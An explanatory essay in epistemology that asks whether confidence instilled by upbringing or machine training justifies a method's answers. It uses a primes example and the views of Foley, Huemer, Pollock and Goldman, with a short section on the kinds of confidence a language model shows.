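# Can Trained Confidence in a Method Justify What the Method Produces?

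## What the question asks

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, a belief is justified when a person holds it properly, whether or not it turns out to be true. People reach many of their beliefs by methods they learned from parents, teachers or books, and they usually trust a method well before they can test it. Developers of language models now produce something similar to this trust through training. The question is whether such trust, however firm, does anything to justify the beliefs or answers a method produces, or whether justification must come from something else, such as how often the method is right or how the learner acquired it.

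Trained confidence is confidence in a method that upbringing, teaching or machine training produced. For example, suppose two learners have different methods for identifying primes, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. One grew up with the rule that a number is prime if and only if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The other learned trial division, which means dividing a number by each prime up to its square root and calling it prime if none of them divides it exactly. For 91 and 97, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Seven goes into 91 thirteen times, so 91 is not prime. None of the four divides 97 exactly, so 97 is prime. Years of practice and praise have left each learner 95% confident in their method.

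The last-digit rule classifies 40 of the numbers from 1 to 100 as prime, and 23 of those classifications (57.5%) are correct. The 17 errors include 9, 21, 49 and 91. The rule also wrongly rejects 2 and 5. Trial division makes no errors if the learner carries it out properly, so that learner's 95% confidence is, if anything, slightly too low. Both learners feel equally sure, so neither can detect this difference in accuracy from that feeling.

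### Truth, justification, excuse and knowledge

Both learners correctly answer "prime" when asked about 97, but the first hardly seems to know it, because that learner looks only at the last digit and would have given the same answer for 87, 91 and 93, which are not prime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) illustrates the point with Hal, a hypochondriac who believes that he has a fatal illness because he cannot help believing it, and who happens by luck to be right. Philosophers traditionally added justification to true belief to exclude this kind of luck.

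Most philosophers accept, however, that a justified belief can be false. Suppose an examiner sets the number 91, but a misprint turns it into 97 on the sheet. The second learner divides carefully and concludes that the examiner's number is prime. This belief is false, but it is justified because the learner had no reason to suspect the sheet and made no mistake in the arithmetic.

A belief can also be true and justified without being knowledge. If the examiner had set 89, which is prime, and the sheet showed 97, the learner's belief that the examiner's number is prime would be justified and true, but true only by accident. Edmund Gettier published cases with this structure in 1963, and most epistemologists concluded from them that knowledge requires something more. *Epistemic Justification*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who checks a broken clock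 at a moment when its hands happen to show the right time.

Excuse is the hardest of the four to distinguish from the others. In *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, Cohen and Comesaña (2013) give a definition on which conduct is justified if it meets the relevant standard, and excusable only if it blamelessly fails to meet it. They discuss a surgeon who kills a patient because a technician with a grievance switched the labels on two bottles. This surgeon has an excuse, but a second surgeon who just assumes that the nearest bottle is the right one does not, even though he also believes he is doing the right thing. Believing that one has met a standard is therefore not enough to excuse failing to meet it.

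The first learner's belief that 91 is prime fails the standard of truth. If every available teacher and textbook endorsed the last-digit rule, blaming the learner seems unfair. But if the learner once noticed that 9 is 3 times 3 and ignored it, the excuse is much weaker. Does the blameless learner have only an excuse, or also a justification?

The answer depends partly on what standard belief has to meet. Timothy Williamson holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge, so someone misled by the evidence has only an excuse. Cohen and Comesaña reply that this leaves out why the first surgeon deserves the excuse, which is that his mistaken belief was rational given his evidence. On their account, he was rationally justified in believing that he was acting rightly, even though the act was wrong. They also allow for excuses that don't rest on a rational belief, as when a minor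 stroke makes a surgeon careless.

In the primes example, then, calling the learner "blameless" leaves open which of two excuses applies. It may have been reasonable to believe the teachers, which would give the learner some justification. Or the upbringing may have left the learner unable to judge the matter at all, which would excuse the learner without providing any justification.

### Confidence in a method, confidence in an answer

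"95% confident in the rule" can mean two things. It can mean that the learner gives a 95% probability to the rule's being correct without exception, or that the learner gives a 95% probability to each answer the rule produces. The two are related, but in one direction only. If the rule is correct, every answer it gives is correct, so a consistent learner's confidence in an answer, before taking in anything else about the number, should be

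P(answer) = 0.95 + 0.05 × P(answer if the rule is wrong),

which is never below 95%. A learner who thinks that a faulty rule would still be right half the time should put the figure at 97.5%. In the other direction the inference breaks down. Someone who is 95% sure of each of 40 verdicts, and treats them as independent, should give only about a 13% chance to all 40 being right (0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times).

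Different evidence bears on each kind of confidence. A single counterexample such as 9 refutes the rule as a universal statement but does little to show how often its answers are wrong. A learner can also be certain that trial division works and still doubt a particular result, because it is easy to make a mistake in a long calculation.

Having good grounds for a belief is also different from holding the belief on those grounds. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, describe this as the difference between having justification to believe something and justifiedly believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the example of Mike Ditka, an American football coach who has excellent reasons to expect the Chicago Bears to win the Super Bowl because they have a superior defence and a strong running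 back. He ignores these reasons and expects the win because of wishful thinking, so he has justification for his belief but does not hold it justifiedly.

Someone who has learned both methods could be in Ditka's position. This learner has checked that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide 97, but answers "prime" because the number ends in 7. If a teacher asks for an explanation, the learner may sincerely cite the divisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* presents Paul Moser's causal account, on which a belief rests on a reason when believing that reason causally sustains it in a nondeviant way. On this account, the relevant process is whatever actually causes the belief, whether or not the believer can describe it, and it may differ from the method the learner can recite.

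### Internalism, externalism, reliability and defeaters

Philosophers disagree about which facts can make a belief justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains the disagreement by comparing two thinkers who are alike on the inside. Internalists hold that the same beliefs are justified for both. Some internalists take "inside" to cover whatever a thinker can find by reflection, while others take it to cover the thinker's mental states, including any that reflection does not reach. Externalists deny that two such thinkers must be justified in the same beliefs. They can still accept that inner facts matter, since a theory on which justification depends on both inner and outer facts is externalist.

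A standard argument for internalism uses a brain in a vat that has exactly the same experiences as an ordinary person. Nearly all its beliefs about its surroundings are false, yet many people judge that it is as justified in holding them as the ordinary person is. Externalists answer that we want justification to connect beliefs to the truth, and the brain's beliefs lack that connection.

Internalists can distinguish between the two equally confident learners without counting their errors. One learner works through a series of divisions and can show them to anyone who asks, while the other looks at a digit. But suppose that both methods have become automatic. Each learner sees a numeral, the word "prime" comes to mind with the same conviction, and neither can recall any steps or lessons. An internalist who counts only present, accessible states now has to give both learners the same standing.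 An externalist can still say that one is better placed, because that learner's process is always right and the other's is often wrong.

Internalists object that a fact nobody can detect from within doesn't help a person decide what to believe. David Armstrong, an early externalist, replied that a correct definition of albinos may be useless for finding albinos. What makes a belief justified may likewise differ from what a person can use to find out whether it is justified. Alvin Goldman, the most influential defender of the view that reliable processes justify beliefs, took a similar position in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), leaving open whether a person with a justified belief knows that it is justified or could state the justification.

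Reliability, in this debate, is the share of a process's outputs that are true over a stated range of cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), justification requires a share well above 50%, though not necessarily 100%, and philosophers have left the exact threshold vague. The share depends heavily on which cases are counted. The last-digit rule's "prime" verdicts are right 57.5% of the time for numbers up to 100, but only 41.5% of the time up to 1,000. Counting all its verdicts up to 100 raises the share to 81%, because most numbers with other endings are not prime. Even a good method's reliability can depend on the range. A learner who always stops after dividing by 7 will classify every number up to 120 correctly but will get 121 wrong, because it is 11 times 11.

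A defeater is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a person who sees widgets that look blue, then comes to believe that a blue light is shining on them. The widgets may still be blue, but their appearance no longer supports that belief as well as it did. Some philosophers also count facts the believer is unaware of as defeaters, and hold that these prevent knowledge but leave justification intact. It was always true that 21 is 3 times 7, and once the first learner works this out, it becomes a reason to distrust the rule. Defeaters can also be misleading. If a respected mathematician falsely told the second learner that trial division fails for a third of all numbers, the learner's belief would be less justified, even though the method would be as reliable as before.

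### What confidence means in a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Its answers can be right or wrong whether or not it has beliefs, and people use "the model's confidence" to mean at least three things.

The most direct form of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its next words. Asked whether 91 is prime, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" most of the remainder. Verbalised confidence is the figure or phrase a model produces when a user asks how sure it is, such as "95%" or "almost certain". The model generates those words in the same way as any others, so they may not match the probability it gave to the answer. Persistence under challenge is whether the model keeps its answer when a user objects. The same model could give "yes" a probability of 0.6, write that it is 95% sure and drop the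 answer as soon as a user disagrees. A claim that training made a model "more confident" should therefore specify which of these changed. Such a claim also doesn't establish how well calibrated the model is, meaning how closely its confidence matches its share of correct answers.

Three kinds of training shape these behaviours. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts poorly. The model picks up patterns in what people have written, including false rules that many writers repeat.

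To train a model on human preferences, developers have people compare its answers, then make the kind they prefer more likely. This training rewards whatever the raters liked, which may be accuracy but may also be fluency or a confident tone.

In training on checkable answers, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. If the program checks nothing else, a faulty procedure is strengthened each time it happens to succeed. The last-digit rule, for example, would be strengthened 81 times if it were used to decide whether each number from 1 to 100 is prime.

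### Four positions

Philosophers have defended four main positions on whether such confidence can justify belief. The first is that a person's felt conviction that something is true can itself justify believing it, unless they have reason to doubt it. The second is that a method's answers are justified only if the method is reliable and the learner acquired it in a suitable way, however sure the learner feels. The third is that a person brought up on a bad method who cannot discover its faults is blameless for using it, but the resulting beliefs are still unjustified. The fourth is that people can have a right to rely on methods so basic that nobody can check them without using them, even without first having evidence that they work.

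## The view that conviction can justify

Few philosophers think that a belief is justified just because someone holds it firmly. John Pollock called that view "preposterous" in *Epistemic Norms* (1987), even though he thought that justification depends entirely on the believer's inner states. Philosophers have seriously defended the broader idea that the believer's own standpoint determines whether a belief is justified, but they disagree about which part of that standpoint counts. For Richard Foley, it is what people would conclude if they thought carefully. For Michael Huemer, it is how things seem to them, and for Pollock, it is the rules of thought they actually follow.

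On this view, someone deciding what to believe can consult only what they already believe, remember and experience. They can test one method by relying on another, but eventually they have to rely on something they haven't tested. Foley (2001), in *Intellectual Self-Trust, Rational Belief, and Invulnerability to Self-Criticism*, concludes that inquiry always involves some trust that further inquiry can't eliminate. He doesn't think this trust should be unlimited, because we know that we make mistakes. *Working Without a Net* (Foley 1993) suggests a source for the limits, since it argues that rational opinions are those that meet our own standards rather than standards imposed from outside.

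### Foley: what would survive reflection

On Foley's account, a belief is rational for a person if, after reflecting carefully enough, they would regard holding it as an effective way to have true beliefs and avoid false ones now. According to Alston (1989), in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, this usually requires an argument for the belief. On reflection, the person must think the argument likely to lead from true premises to a true conclusion and find no good reason to suspect the premises. A few beliefs need no argument, because the person would take the mere fact of holding them as reason enough. The standards are the person's own deepest ones, whether or not following them leads to the truth.

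Foley (2001) applies the same idea to methods. He says people should trust a method in proportion to how confident they are that it is reliable and to the "depth" of that confidence, which is roughly how well it would hold up if they kept thinking.

The last-digit learner is very confident, but that confidence may have little depth. Anyone who knows the times tables up to ten can already correct six of the rule's 17 false "prime" verdicts up to 100, since 9, 21, 27, 49, 63 and 81 all appear in those tables. A few minutes' thought would turn up 3 times 3, and the learner, who understands what a prime is, would then reject the rule. Because Foley asks what the learner would conclude after reflection, believing that 91 is prime because of the rule is irrational even before the learner has reflected.

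But suppose the teachers also taught the learner to treat every apparent counterexample as a slip in arithmetic, and no amount of reflection would lead the learner to trust their own multiplication over the teachers. The learner's confidence is then deep, so Foley's account makes the belief about 91 rational. Foley accepts results of this kind. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* quotes him as asking for opinions "capable of withstanding one's own, most severe critical scrutiny", and as allowing that a brain in a vat could have such opinions and still be wrong about almost everything.

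### Huemer: how things seem

Michael Huemer defended a simpler principle, which he calls phenomenal conservatism, in *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001) and in later papers. It holds that if something seems true to a person, and they have no defeater, they thereby have at least some justification for believing it. A seeming is a state in which something strikes a person as true, before they decide whether to believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines with differently angled arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, so that person has the seeming without the belief. Huemer counts memories and intellectual intuitions as seemings, along with perceptions, so the principle covers mathematics.

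He also argues that critics of phenomenal conservatism must rely on it themselves. People form nearly all their beliefs because of how things seem to them, and critics form the belief that phenomenal conservatism is false in the same way. If seemings didn't justify beliefs, that belief would be unjustified. A reliabilist can agree that people form beliefs this way but reply that seemings justify beliefs only when seemings of that kind are usually right.

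Huemer's principle gives the last-digit learner some justification for believing that 91 is prime, but the source of that justification can change with training. At first, only the rule seems true, because the learner remembers being taught it, and the learner infers from it that 91 is prime. After years of practice, 91 itself may look prime, much as a misspelled word looks wrong to a good speller. Once the learner notices that 9 is 3 times 3, they have a defeater, even if 91 still looks prime.

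None of this depends on the 95% figure. A learner could be 95% confident out of habit, without anything seeming true to them, and a cautious learner could have a vivid seeming but not trust it. The principle also doesn't show that 95% is the right level of confidence, since "some justification" may fall well short of that.

### Pollock: following the norms one has internalised

According to Pollock, a belief is justified if and only if the person holds it in conformity with their own epistemic norms, which are rules about when one may believe something. For example, if a thing looks red to you and you have no reason to think it isn't, you may believe that it is red. People seldom put such rules into words. Pollock compares following them to riding a bicycle. A learner is told to turn the handlebars to the right when the bicycle leans right, and later does so without thinking. The experienced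 rider is still following the rule, and can break it when distracted.

People break their epistemic norms too. A friend of Pollock's once drove off on a day that turned unseasonably cold. Pollock wondered whether she had taken a coat, found himself thinking that she must have, and then realised he had no reason to believe it. Pollock thinks we know better than to indulge in wishful thinking even while we are doing it, so his moment of assurance about the coat gave him no justification.

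Pollock distinguishes norms from the ways of reasoning they permit. Someone who discovers that their visions reliably come true may start relying on them without a new norm, because ordinary inductive reasoning already permits it. The last-digit rule is a learned technique of the same sort. The learner applies it as smoothly as a cyclist steers, but whether they may use it depends on more basic norms about trusting teachers and generalising from examples. A learner with apparently competent teachers and no known counterexample may well be justified, but one who has noticed the problem with 9 isn't, even if the rule has become automatic.

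Pollock holds that a person's norms determine which concepts they have. So if the rule really is the learner's basic norm for applying the word "prime", the learner would have a different concept that happens to share our word, and would be right to apply it to 91. Pollock needs the claim that norms determine concepts to avoid relativism. Without it, two people could hold the same belief for the same reasons, but only one would be justified, simply because their norms differed.

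Plantinga (1993), in *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*, argues that the claim is false. A paranoid man concludes from a slight squint that Fred is out to get him. We call him paranoid because he believes the same thing we would believe if we thought Fred was out to get him, but believes it on bad grounds. Similarly, a learner who accepts the usual definition of a prime but applies it badly still has our concept. If Plantinga is right, Pollock hasn't explained why people's own norms must be correct. Greco (1990), in *Internalism and Epistemically Responsible Belief*, defends a form of internalism that avoids this difficulty by requiring correct rules of reasoning, but this means that following one's own rules is no longer enough.

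### The deceived thinker

The best-known argument for the believer's standpoint is a more developed version of the brain-in-a-vat argument. Stewart Cohen set it out in *Justification and Truth* (1984), and philosophers call it the new evil demon problem, after the deceiving demon Descartes imagined.

In Cohen's version, a demon gives a victim the same experiences and memories as an ordinary person who sees a table and remembers buying it. The victim reasons from them in the same way and with the same care, but there is no table, and the processes that produce the victim's beliefs about the world are unreliable. Still, it is hard to name anything the victim ought to have done differently. So if the ordinary person's beliefs are justified, the victim's are too. Justification therefore doesn't require reliability, and whatever justifies the two people's beliefs is something they share.

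Alvin Goldman later answered by separating two kinds of justification and allowing the victim only the weaker one. But even if the argument succeeds completely, it doesn't establish that conviction justifies the two people's beliefs, because they also share their experiences, their memories and the quality of their reasoning. Cohen compared two victims of the same demon, one who reasons carefully from experience and one who relies on guesswork and wishful thinking. Both are nearly always wrong, but the careful one seems better justified, even if the careless one is more confident. The argument therefore supports careful thinkers who have been unlucky, without showing that confidence itself can justify a belief.

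The careful victim corresponds to the learner who uses trial division. A demon could make a remainder appear on the page whenever that learner divides 91 by 7. The learner would check the work several times and conclude that 91 is prime, and many people would say that this belief is justified. Nobody is interfering with the last-digit learner, who could find out that 91 is 7 times 13 by doing the division.

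### Norms a person can use

Pollock's own argument starts from the view that the main questions of epistemology are first-person ones, in which a thinker wants to know what to believe and needs epistemic norms to guide that decision. He concludes that norms must guide thought while it is happening, as a cyclist's habits guide riding. The thinker can't rely on looking them up in a rulebook, because applying a written rule would first take justified beliefs about what the rule requires and whether the present case falls under it, and getting those beliefs would mean applying further rules, without end. Nor can norms work only by correcting mistakes afterwards, since the reasoning that does the correcting might itself be wishful.

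Habits can respond only to what the nervous system can detect. Pollock points out that a cyclist's brain has no direct access to whether the bicycle is leaning. It has access to sensations of balance from the inner ear and to the rider's belief that the bicycle is leaning, so the rider learns to steer in response to those. Similarly, people can learn to draw an inference when they think it is reliable, but no one can learn to draw it only when it is in fact reliable. Pollock concludes that a norm that mentions actual reliability couldn't guide anybody. He repeats the point for all thinking systems, human or artificial, in *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*.

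One objection is that a norm stated in terms of inner states can still be criticized for its results. Two archers may both know how to hit a target, but if one is more reliable, that archer clearly has the better technique. Pollock raises this example himself and replies that reasoning is different. When people discover that a kind of inference often goes wrong, their existing norms require them to stop relying on it. If they haven't discovered this, they can't follow advice to reason differently.

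That reply works if the only purpose of judging a belief is to advise the person who holds it. Alston describes a different purpose. Someone choosing between candidates for a senior post wants to know how each usually forms beliefs about business decisions. If a candidate had good evidence for a conclusion but reached it on some quite unsuitable basis, Alston would count that against the candidate. This assesses the candidate's beliefs without offering the candidate advice. Pollock allows that such judgments may have a point, though he denies that they concern justification as epistemologists have traditionally understood it. Lockie, in *The Regulative and the Theoretical in Epistemology*, suggests that much of the dispute disappears once we accept that different accounts of justification serve different purposes, and he assigns knowledge to the theoretical purpose alone.

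The argument's second weakness bears more directly on conviction. Usability is at most a necessary condition for a good norm. "Believe whatever you feel sure of" is very easy to use, since people can generally tell how sure they feel. Pollock rejects it anyway, so he must be relying on something besides usability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman argued in 1980 that internalists can't supply this extra condition by their own rules. If a procedure is correct because it usually leads to the truth, a thinker can't find out by reflection whether it is correct. Pollock answers that our norms are correct because they constitute our concepts, which is the claim Plantinga attacks.

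### The fanatic and the lottery ticket

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman tested a cruder version of the view, that a belief is justified if the person who holds it is psychologically incapable of doubting it. A religious fanatic may be unable to doubt the tenets of a faith. During the Watergate affair, an admirer of President Nixon may have been so dazzled by the office that no evidence could shake their belief in his honesty. Neither belief is justified. Goldman thought this was because of how such beliefs come about, and that any principle that ignores the causes of beliefs will face similar counterexamples.

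Pollock and Huemer can deal with the Nixon admirer fairly easily. The evidence against Nixon is a defeater, and the admirer who disregards it breaks norms they follow elsewhere. The fanatic is harder, because the creed may not conflict with any evidence the fanatic has. Huemer can correctly say that being unable to give up a belief is different from its seeming true, but this helps only if the creed doesn't also seem true.

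The fanatic is the hardest case for Foley, since a belief that nothing can shift will also survive reflection. In *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality*, Plantinga imagines a man with a brain disorder who believes that his head is made of glass. He wraps it in cotton, wears a football helmet and keeps away from oak trees when the acorns are falling. The more he reflects, the more firmly he believes it, so Foley's account makes the belief rational. Plantinga objects that the belief would have little or no warrant, his term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, though he notes that Foley never claimed it would. The case still exposes a problem for any use of Foley's test on trained confidence, because reflection catches only the errors that the training left the learner able to recognise, and more thorough training leaves fewer of them.

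The opposite worry is that very weak states will count as justification. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan describes a position she calls permissive internalism, on which a belief is justified if the person is inclined to hold it and has no undefeated evidence that it is defective. This would justify the beliefs of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no idea that he has this power. Srinivasan objects that it would also justify someone in believing, purely on a hunch, that their lottery ticket will win.

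A defender could answer that anyone who understands lotteries knows the odds, and that the odds defeat the hunch. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on a peculiarity of lotteries. Srinivasan's other example is a white woman who is used to privilege, suddenly finds herself treated as an equal, and has a hunch that she is the victim of racial discrimination. She may know of no odds that count against it. Pollock makes a similar point with a man named Jones, into whose head the belief pops that exactly 312,642 redheads live in New Zealand. Jones knows too little about the country to have evidence against the figure, yet nobody would call him justified. (He might reflect that such exact guesses are rarely right, but that wouldn't explain what was supposed to support the belief in the first place.)

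Pollock limits this conclusion to human beings, who sometimes have beliefs pop into their heads. He suggests that a thinking system with tighter control over how its beliefs arose might never acquire such beliefs, and that it could then be acceptable to treat all its beliefs as justified until something counted against them. But much of that justification would then come from the system's design.

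Huemer answers the lottery objection by distinguishing hunches from seemings. A person with a hunch feels inclined to believe something, whereas a person looking at a white wall has an experience that presents the wall as white. Most people recognise this difference in clear cases, but the practised learner, who sees 91 and has the word "prime" come to mind with conviction, is harder to classify. Some defenders of intuition ask for more. Elijah Chudnoff holds that an intuition justifies a belief when it also seems to make the person aware of what makes the belief true. Someone who arranges nine dots in a three-by-three square, for example, can see why 9 isn't prime. The last-digit learner has no comparable experience when looking at 91, but neither does an expert who recognises primes at a glance after years of trial division and no longer recalls any steps. A requirement strict enough to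 exclude the learner would also exclude the expert, at least until the expert does the division again.

### Seemings produced by training or desire

Even genuine seemings can have bad origins. In a 2005 example from Peter Markie, an expert and a novice gold prospector look at the same nugget in a pan, and it seems to both to be gold. The expert's seeming comes from a learned ability to recognise gold by sight, and the novice's comes from a strong desire to find some. If neither has a defeater, phenomenal conservatism implies that both have justification for believing it is gold. Most people who hear the example think the expert is better justified.

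The expert's seeming is also a product of training, so the example gives no reason to distrust trained seemings in general. The seemings differ in what shaped them, and the expert's was shaped by contact with real gold and correction after mistakes. Similarly, 97 might seem prime to one learner because of thousands of successful divisions, and to another because teachers praised the answer "prime" whenever a number ended in 7. If the first learner's seeming justifies more than the second's, then justification depends on how a seeming was acquired and not only on how strong it is.

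Plantinga's discussion of Pollock includes a case even closer to the primes example. Alien scientists alter a man's mind so that every third number from 25 to 199 strikes him as prime, with the same feeling of obviousness that he gets from the primality of 5. Only 18 of these 59 numbers are prime. Plantinga argues that if the man's norms permit beliefs that come with such a feeling, he is following his norms, and his beliefs are justified on Pollock's account. But they have little warrant, so even the true ones wouldn't be knowledge. The list includes 28, however, and anyone who knows that 28 is even immediately has a defeater for the belief that it is prime. For the example to work, the scientists would have to stop the man from noticing obvious factors, or use only numbers like 91, whose factors are less familiar.

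Susanna Siegel described a further problem in work published in 2012. In her example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her when they meet. If that look justifies her belief, then an unsupported belief has gained support from evidence it produced itself. Philosophers call this influence of beliefs and desires on experience cognitive penetration.

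Training could do the same for the last-digit rule. Suppose the learner got the rule from a source they had good reason to distrust, so inferring from it gave them no justification. They then apply it thousands of times, until numbers ending in 7 simply look prime. On Huemer's principle, when a number looks prime to them, they now have some justification for believing that it is, although they have only practised the rule since learning it.

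Huemer has defended his principle against cases like these by accepting that the novice prospector has some justification. The novice doesn't know where the seeming came from, and from their point of view, the nugget might as well look like gold for good reasons. Another fault, such as the novice's habit of letting desire affect what they see, can explain the critics' unease. If the novice finds out about that influence, they acquire a defeater. Alston reports that Foley takes a similar view of beliefs with disreputable origins, holding that we are then criticising a flaw in the believer's character or mental equipment rather than the belief. Alston doesn't see why judging how a belief arose is any less a judgment of the belief than judging whether the person could, on reflection, find an argument for it.

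How much defeaters can rule out depends on what evidence the believer encounters. Alston imagines a woman who overrates her intuition and thinks she can tell just by looking at people that they habitually betray confidences. She never meets evidence against this, partly because she shields herself from it. On an account that counts only the defeaters she has, avoiding the evidence preserves her justification. Defenders can add that she ought to have looked, which handles her case but makes her justification depend on facts about what she would have found. A last-digit learner who never multiplies anything is in much the same position. So is one whose schoolbooks contain only examples that fit the rule, though this learner has done nothing to avoid the truth.

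### Where firmness makes a difference

One way to test whether conviction itself contributes to justification in these accounts is to change it and hold everything else fixed. Suppose further training raises the last-digit learner's confidence in the rule from 60% to 95%. The learner gains no new evidence, and numbers ending in 7 look just as prime to it as before.

On Huemer's principle, the learner's extra confidence adds no justification, because the seemings are the same. It adds none on Pollock's view either, and it may even violate the learner's norms if they supported only 60% confidence. Plantinga argues that such norms would have to cover how firmly we believe things as well as what we believe. For example, someone driving through Chicago who glimpses what looks like a hippopotamus shouldn't be as sure that they saw one as they are that Chicago is in Illinois.

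Of the three accounts, only Foley's allows firm conviction in a method to help justify what the method produces. He says that people should trust a method in proportion to their confidence in its reliability, so the training does raise how much the learner should trust the rule, provided that the new confidence is deep. This condition excludes confidence that the learner would abandon after thinking about 3 times 3, but not confidence that the training has made strong enough to survive such thoughts. A learner with the second kind of confidence is entitled, by Foley's standard, to rely more heavily on the rule even though it is no more accurate than before.

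Foley can reply that he never offered rationality as a guarantee of truth. Alston quotes him as saying that he has no argument that his perspective is intrinsically more important than others, and that calling it "purely epistemic" is a stipulation. In response, Alston thinks that when we find out people's beliefs are rational in this sense, we learn how consistent they are and how well their beliefs fit their own deepest standards. But Foley himself takes the goal to be believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, and a person's beliefs could all meet his test even if most of them were false.

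## The view that only a reliable and properly acquired method justifies

Unlike Foley, reliabilists think justification depends on how often the ways a person forms beliefs lead to the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines process reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Goldman set out the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?*, and in the 1980s he added conditions on methods that people learn. Under those conditions, confidence in a method never helps justify an answer, although doubt about the method can prevent the answer from being justified.

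### Why the cause of a belief matters

Goldman first looked for counterexamples to other principles of justification. One principle was that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. His counterexample in *What Is Justified Belief?* is Humperdink, who studies pseudo-logic with Elmer Fraud, a man he has no reason to trust. Fraud has taught him that any statement consisting of at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink meets such a statement, and its seventh alternative is "I exist". Nobody can believe that statement and be wrong, because a person must exist to believe anything. But Humperdink doesn't notice this. He believes the statement only because it has at least 40 alternatives, so his belief isn't justified.

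In another example, two imaginary laws of nature govern a brain state, B. Anyone in B believes that they are in B, and only B produces that belief, so the belief is never wrong. A surgeon operating on a man's brain puts him into B, and the man suddenly believes that he is in B. The laws guarantee that he is right, but Goldman thinks we would hardly call him justified.

Arithmetic raises the same difficulty because a true statement of arithmetic couldn't have been false. Goldman imagines a man named Nelson who believes a complicated mathematical truth through confused reasoning. The last-digit learner's true belief that 97 is prime has the same fault.

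Goldman blames the causes of these beliefs, as he does with the fanatic and the Nixon admirer, and he counts whatever sustains a belief among its causes. He argues that bad causes, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while good ones, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, usually lead to truth. Justification also seems to increase with reliability. Someone who glimpses a mountain goat far away is less justified in believing that it is a goat than someone who gets a good look at 30 yards, and distant glimpses are more often wrong.

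An internalist can explain the goat example too, because a good look gives a person a more detailed experience. The two theories give different results only when people have the same inner states but differ in reliability, as with the two primes learners whose methods have become automatic.

### Goldman's two principles

Some processes start from beliefs and others don't, so Goldman gives each kind its own principle, which he labels 6A and 6B. In slightly simplified form, they are:

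(6A) If a belief results directly from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs, the belief is justified.

(6B) A belief is justified if it results directly from a conditionally reliable process whose input beliefs are justified.

A closing clause adds that no other beliefs are justified. A process is conditionally reliable if a large enough share of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Reasoning has to be judged by this weaker standard because even perfect reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises. So does memory, because it can't turn a false belief into a true one.

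When the second learner reads the number 97, vision produces the belief that the sheet shows 97, which is justified under principle 6A. Division then uses this belief, along with remembered facts such as 7 times 13 being 91, to produce the belief that 97 is prime, which is justified under 6B. If a misprint has changed the examiner's 91 to 97, the learner has a false but justified belief about which number the examiner set. Under 6B, the learner's false conclusion that the examiner's number is prime is then also justified.

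Long calculations are a problem for 6B. To show that a number just below a million is prime, the learner has to divide it by all 168 primes below 1,000. Someone who gets each division right 99% of the time will complete all 168 without an error only about 18% of the time. Under 6B, the final belief is still justified, because 6B is applied one step at a time and each step is highly reliable. Goldman replies to this sort of objection in a note. He says that he is describing our ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without thinking about long chains, and that a more ambitious theory could be stricter.

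Goldman calls his theory historical because a belief's justification depends on how the person came to hold it. He contrasts it with "current time-slice" theories, on which only the person's situation at the moment of belief matters. On the historical theory, a belief can still be justified if the person once had compelling evidence for it but has forgotten that evidence and can no longer defend the belief. The expert who recognises primes at a glance is in this position. Goldman also points out that people can't always report their mental operations, as with people with savant abilities who can't explain how they calculate.

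Goldman recognises a sense in which the last step in forming a belief can justify it on its own. Someone who reasons soundly from beliefs that include some unjustified ones has done as well as they could from that starting point. He calls this terminal-phase reliabilism but thinks it has less to do with knowledge, which requires every earlier step to be sound too.

The two principles leave it unclear how to treat a learned rule. Suppose the first learner consciously reasons that every number ending in 1 is prime, that 91 ends in 1, and that 91 is therefore prime. This form of inference never leads from true beliefs to a false one, so whether the conclusion is justified depends on whether the belief in the rule is. If the learner acquired that belief by trusting teachers, and trusting teachers is a reliable process, then both the belief in the rule and the belief that 91 is prime are justified.

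Now suppose practice has made the rule automatic, so the learner sees the final digit and answers without thinking of the rule. The relevant process is then the step from digit to answer. That step is often wrong when the answer is "prime", so the same answer may no longer be justified. It would be odd if practice alone could remove a belief's justification. Goldman's later conditions avoid this result by assessing the rule itself, at least if a rule that someone consciously reasons from counts as a method.

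### Three conditions on a learned method

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) and a paper of 1988, Goldman distinguished built-in processes, such as vision, from learned methods, such as statistical tests. A belief that comes from a method is strongly justified, his term for a belief formed in a proper way, only if it meets three conditions, which Mattey, in *Reliabilism*, summarises. The method must be reliable. The person must have acquired it through processes or methods that are themselves reliable or meta-reliable, meaning that they tend to produce reliable methods. And nothing in the person's state of mind may undermine the method. (Goldman also allowed a weak kind of justification for blameless beliefs that don't meet this standard.)

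Alston writes in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* that Goldman, in his 1986 book, tentatively required more than 50% of the beliefs from built-in processes to be true but did not choose an exact threshold. If that standard also applied to methods, the last-digit rule's "prime" verdicts would meet it for numbers up to 100 but not for numbers up to 1,000.

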